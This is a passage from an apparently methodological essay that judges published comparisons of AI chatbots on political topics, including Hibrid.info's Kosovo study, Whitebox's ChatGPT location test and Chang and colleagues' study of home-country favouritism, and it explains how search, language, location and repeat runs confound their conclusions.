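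A tester should run all four combinations of model and documents at about the same time, because a model's results can change between rounds of testing. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed mechanics problems in one round and 13 of 18 in a later one. Chance could explain some of that rise, but the paper cautions that the companies may have changed the models between rounds. Its later experiments started all the conditions for each model within seconds of one another.

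With a full record, someone else can give the saved pages to the same models and recalculate the contributions, even after the websites have changed. They can't repeat the original search, because the company's index will have changed too. If the company has withdrawn the model version, they can still check the coding and the arithmetic, but they can rerun the whole crossed test only if the model's weights are downloadable.

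## Judging published comparisons between assistants

Most researchers who compare chatbots want to know what people see when they ask about politics or history, and few set out to explain why two assistants disagree. Problems arise when someone uses the results to explain a disagreement, for example by blaming it on the country where a company is based.

To judge such an explanation, a reader needs to know what the researchers varied, what they kept the same, whether they repeated their questions and whether the assistants could search.

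### Comparing finished products

In 2025, the Kosovan fact-checking group Hibrid.info compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek's chatbot and Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Mehmeti (2026), who led the research, describes it in *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*. Her team wrote 100 standard prompts about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and disputes elsewhere, such as those over Crimea and Cyprus. They entered each prompt in a new chat and used a separate account for each theme, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They then checked the answers for accuracy, measured how similar their meanings were and interviewed experts to help interpret the results.

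Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best and often worded their answers alike, while Alice refused or evaded the most questions and showed the most ideological slant. These results don't establish that Alice's answers reflect Russian control, because the three products differ in developer, training and filters, and perhaps in their search engines too. Mehmeti doesn't say whether any of them searched the web, or whether the team asked any question twice.

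The language of the questions may also have affected the results. Euronews (2026) describes a Policy Genome study that asked six chatbots, in different languages, seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice refused the questions in English. If the Hibrid.info team also used English, some of Alice's refusals may have been due more to the language than to Kosovo. A tester could check by asking Alice both political and harmless questions in English and Russian. If Alice refuses to name the capital of Albania in English, the language is the more likely cause. If it answers that question but refuses to discuss Kosovo in either language, the cause is more likely to be the subject.

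ChatGPT and DeepSeek may give similar answers because they learned from much of the same text, or because their searches found the same pages. If their answers stay just as similar with search turned off, shared pages aren't needed to explain the similarity. Answers that score as similar in meaning can also disagree on facts. Software that compares meanings can score "Kosovo is an independent state" as very similar to "Kosovo is not an independent state".

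Mehmeti cautions that the research does not establish coordination between developers and political actors, and that not every error reflects deliberate manipulation. Her main conclusion, that people can get different accounts of political reality depending on which chatbot they ask, doesn't depend on the cause. To find the cause, the team could give all three models the same passages about Kosovo, as BordIRlines did for disputed territories.

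Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of the same kind in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. In 2025, they tested the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 topics from 15 countries, including elections in Egypt and the health service in Britain. For each topic, one group of experts prepared a short reference text. A second group questioned the chatbots in English and local languages, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

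| Chatbot | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Grok | 4.59 |
| Gemini | 4.35 |
| ChatGPT | 4.10 |
| Perplexity | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 |
| Meta AI | 3.63 |

The report's text gives no averages for Claude and Copilot. Like NPR and NewsGuard's comparison of chatbots with search engines, this ranking shows which products did better but not which part of each product caused the difference.

The researchers do not report whether the chatbots searched, and they mention retrieval only as something companies may change without notice. They observe that Grok and Gemini tended to give more recent election and migration figures, which could be because those two searched more often or because their models had later training cutoffs.

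Anyone with the saved answers could look for signs that an assistant searched. An answer almost certainly relied on search if it describes a court ruling from three months after the model's documented cutoff or includes working links to recent articles. But an assistant may search and still mention nothing recent. The Stanford-led news audit addressed this problem directly by repeating some of its questions with search off.

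Search could also explain the differences between countries. Dragomir and colleagues link higher scores to the amount of material about a country in "global corpora", the large collections of text from which models learn, but a search engine also has more pages about a well-documented country. The pattern isn't entirely clear either. The researchers conclude that chatbots serve Britain, Spain, Canada and Japan better than Indonesia, Argentina and Peru, but Brazil and Egypt also had overall averages above 4.10.

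The country scores are weaker evidence than the chatbot scores for other reasons. All eight chatbots were tested on the same topics, but each country had its own. Romania's were healthcare and drug use, and Mexico's were judicial reform and sexual diversity. If different experts scored different countries, a strict panel could also have lowered a country's average. The gap between the higher- and lower-scoring countries was also small, at about half a point.

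The averages also seem to rest on few scores. The evaluators sent each topic's questions in large numbers, but every country average that the report quotes for a single measure is a multiple of one-sixteenth, allowing for rounding. Averaging sixteen whole-number scores, one for each of eight chatbots on two topics, would produce this pattern. If the researchers calculated the averages this way, changing one score by one point would move a country's average by about 0.06, which is the entire range in factuality across Mexico, Romania and Colombia (3.75 to 3.81).

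The comparison doesn't separate the effects of language and location from other factors. The researchers combined English and local-language answers into one score per topic, so a reader can't tell whether Indonesia's lower scores came from the answers in Indonesian. Scoring the existing answers separately by language would help. The report also doesn't state where the requests came from. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Verification Note* (2026) describes a standardized set of prompts across the 15 countries, which could mean that people asked from each country or only that they asked about it.

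The study still suits its purpose. Dragomir and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary users see when they open a free assistant, and they describe their scores as a snapshot. Turning search off or supplying documents would have given them a worse answer.

### Comparing answers from different countries

The Hibrid.info team also asked three questions in English from each of six countries: Kosovo, Albania, North Macedonia, Montenegro, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers, with some variation on the most disputed topics. Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others and sometimes mixed languages within an answer.

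In a podcast covered in Telegrafi's *Inteligjenca Artificiale po e fuqizon dezinformimin*, Mehmeti said this showed that geography and the wording of a question affect the answer. The test she describes used the same questions everywhere, so it couldn't show an effect of wording. Without repeat runs in each country, it also can't separate the effect of geography from chance.

Chance could matter a great deal with only three questions. Suppose that Alice refuses half of such questions at random, wherever the user is. The chance that it refuses all three from a particular country is (1/2)³, or one in eight. The chance that this happens in at least one of the six countries is

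1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 0.55

So Alice would probably seem to refuse everything in at least one country, even though location had no effect. Asking each question ten times from each country would make this very unlikely.

Location might have caused the answers in Russian, since a service could choose a language from the user's internet address. But if different people sent the questions, their browsers or phones may have had different language settings. Keeping the device settings the same and changing only the network would separate these explanations.

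Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a similar comparison by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers. Whitebox gave ChatGPT identical prompts about Israel's conduct in Gaza, self-defence, occupation and war crimes from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The answers were broadly similar, but those in Israel emphasised security, those in the United States international law, those in Turkey regional power and those in Spain human rights.

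Ynetnews attributes the differences to both location and language, but the comparison can't show that both matter. If the prompts were identical in every country, the language of the question can't explain the differences. If Whitebox translated them into each country's language, language and location changed together, and either one could be the whole cause.

A separate test of language would settle this. The tester asks in Hebrew and in Spanish from both Israel and Spain, several times each, and records a specific feature of the answers. With invented figures, these might be the shares of answers that cite a human rights organization:

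| | Question in Hebrew | Question in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Asked from Israel | 20% | 60% |
| Asked from Spain | 25% | 65% |

The results for Hebrew questions from Israel and Spanish questions from Spain differ by 45 percentage points. The other two combinations show that language accounts for 40 of those points and location for five, but someone who compared only the first two might attribute the difference to location. Repeating the test with search off would help to show whether language affects the results through the pages ChatGPT finds or through the model itself.

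Whitebox also names training data, current web searches and sources considered authoritative in each region as influences on AI answers. Training data can't explain the differences by itself, because a model has the same training in Madrid as in Tel Aviv. Training could still matter if the language changed or if the application gave the model the user's location. Users in different countries may also have received different models. A record of the model version would help rule this out.

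Ynetnews does not report whether search was on. It says the American answers drew on *The Washington Post* and Pew Research, and the Spanish ones on Amnesty International and *El País*. That suggests ChatGPT searched for at least some answers, although a model can also name an organization from memory. The article doesn't give the number of prompts, mention repeat runs, or specify whether Whitebox used the app or the API. If Whitebox used the API with a VPN and declared no location, ChatGPT may have treated all four countries alike, as it did in Chen and Koudas's audit.

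Repeat runs matter particularly for political questions. During Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the civil liberties group Liberties invented five voters, each with views close to those of one party, and tested each profile ten times on both ChatGPT and Gemini. Telegrafi's *Këshillat për votimin në zgjedhje nga chatbot-et e inteligjencës artificiale*, which relays a report in the *Guardian*, describes materially different answers to identical prompts. The chatbots matched some profiles with radically different parties in successive runs.

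ChatGPT answered more consistently when voters shared the views of Fidesz, the governing party at the time. Even then, it named Fidesz as the only party to vote for in about half of its answers and presented it as a leading option in the rest. Two runs of the same prompt would differ about half the time on whether Fidesz was the only recommendation.

Repeating the Whitebox prompts would have shown whether two answers from Israel differed in tone as much as an answer from Israel and one from Spain. Tone is also easy to misjudge when the reader knows where an answer came from. A stricter test would be to translate all the answers into one language, remove the names of local outlets and ask a judge to guess the country. With four countries, a judge guessing at random would be right about a quarter of the time, and would get 16 or more out of 40 right in fewer than 3 percent of tests.

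Ynetnews also reports that Whitebox promotes generative engine optimization, which aims to influence how AI systems present information. The company advises Israel and its supporters to address moral, legal and humanitarian arguments in the sources that AI systems read. This advice depends on the assumption that different sources caused the different answers, which the comparison did not test. As a company that tracks AI answers, Whitebox also has a commercial interest in finding that they vary and that clients can change them. The findings may still be right, but they would be much easier to trust if the prompts and full answers were published.

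### Comparing models through their APIs

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) controlled their comparison much more tightly in *Do language models favor their home countries?* They sent the same survey questions to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral through the companies' official APIs between 3 and 5 March 2025. The models rated six world leaders on four policy areas, as well as several countries and the United Nations, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The researchers collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses per model.

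The article doesn't state whether search was on, but it describes no search tool, so search was probably off. This is slightly less certain for Grok, because the article describes Grok's data as including real-time posts from the social network X.

The models showed limited home-country favouritism. DeepSeek rated China's president, Xi Jinping, higher than the other three models did, but it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi. Of the countries and regions in the survey, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

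Even that doesn't show that nationality caused the result, because DeepSeek was the only Chinese model tested. The cause could be its training data, its filters or some other choice by one company. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to trace a bias to its source. It would help to test several models from each country, as Wang and Suresh did when they studied which country's rules chatbots assume.

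The language test is more informative because the model stayed the same. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese instead of English. The OpenAI model's ratings varied by language in much the same way, though it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. If search was off, the differences between languages can't be due to the models retrieving different pages.

Thousands of repeat ratings make chance an unlikely explanation for large gaps, but they also make tiny gaps statistically significant. If each of the four models rates one leader 1,200 times, with a standard deviation of half a point, a gap of about 0.05 points would be significant under the test the researchers used to compare pairs of models. The size of each gap therefore matters as well as its significance. Repeats also don't show whether rewording the question would change the ranking.

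In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to agree with falsehoods about that leader. They assigned DeepSeek and the OpenAI model an attitude towards a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, then asked how far each agreed with false statements, such as that Vladimir Putin, "as a strong leader", rides bears. Agreement with flattering falsehoods rose as the assigned attitude became more favourable, and they conclude that greater favourability increases agreement with misinformation.

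The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model told to admire Putin may just be following that instruction when it agrees that he rides bears. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's own slightly higher rating of Putin would lead it to repeat falsehoods to an ordinary user. A more direct test would leave out the assigned attitude and check whether models that rate a leader higher also accept more false praise of that leader.

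The researchers also examined the text that DeepSeek produced while working out its answers. In one case, DeepSeek wrote that it should avoid commenting on China's domestic policies, then gave a final answer praising Xi. The researchers interpret this as direct evidence of a guardrail, a rule that limits what the model may say. It is good evidence of avoidance, which the ratings alone would hide, but it doesn't show whether the avoidance came from training or from an instruction the provider added.

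Two details make the study harder to repeat. The article calls the OpenAI model GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-4o elsewhere. It also mentions a test of DeepSeek through a VPN in Hong Kong, to guard against differences across borders, but its main text does not report the result.

Chang and colleagues measured attitudes, and there is no correct rating of Xi to check them against. Their results can help explain why one assistant describes a leader more warmly than another, but they are much less relevant to why two assistants report different numbers of evacuees from a flood.

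### What each study supports

The last two rows of the table show, for comparison, two studies that controlled their search conditions more closely.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Search | Repeat runs | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibrid.info, 100 prompts | The whole product | Prompts; a new chat each time | Not reported | Not reported | Alice refused or evaded more of these questions than ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
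| Hibrid.info, six countries | Country, for each product | Three questions in English | Not reported | Not reported | Alice's answers varied more than those of the other two |
| Whitebox | Country and possibly language | ChatGPT; the content of the prompts | Not reported | Not reported | Some ChatGPT answers collected in four countries differed in emphasis |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Product, topic and language | Scoring scale; free versions | Not reported | Many prompts, but no measure of noise | Experts scored the free versions of Grok and Gemini above those of DeepSeek and Meta AI |
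| Chang and colleagues | Model; language for two models | Survey questions; three-day period | Not reported, probably off | Yes | DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin higher than three Western models did in March 2025 |
| Chen and Koudas | Declared or network location | Assistant and questions | On | Yes | Location can change which websites ChatGPT and Gemini cite |
| BordIRlines | Model, documents and language | The passages each model received | Off | Yes | Models can answer differently from the same passages |
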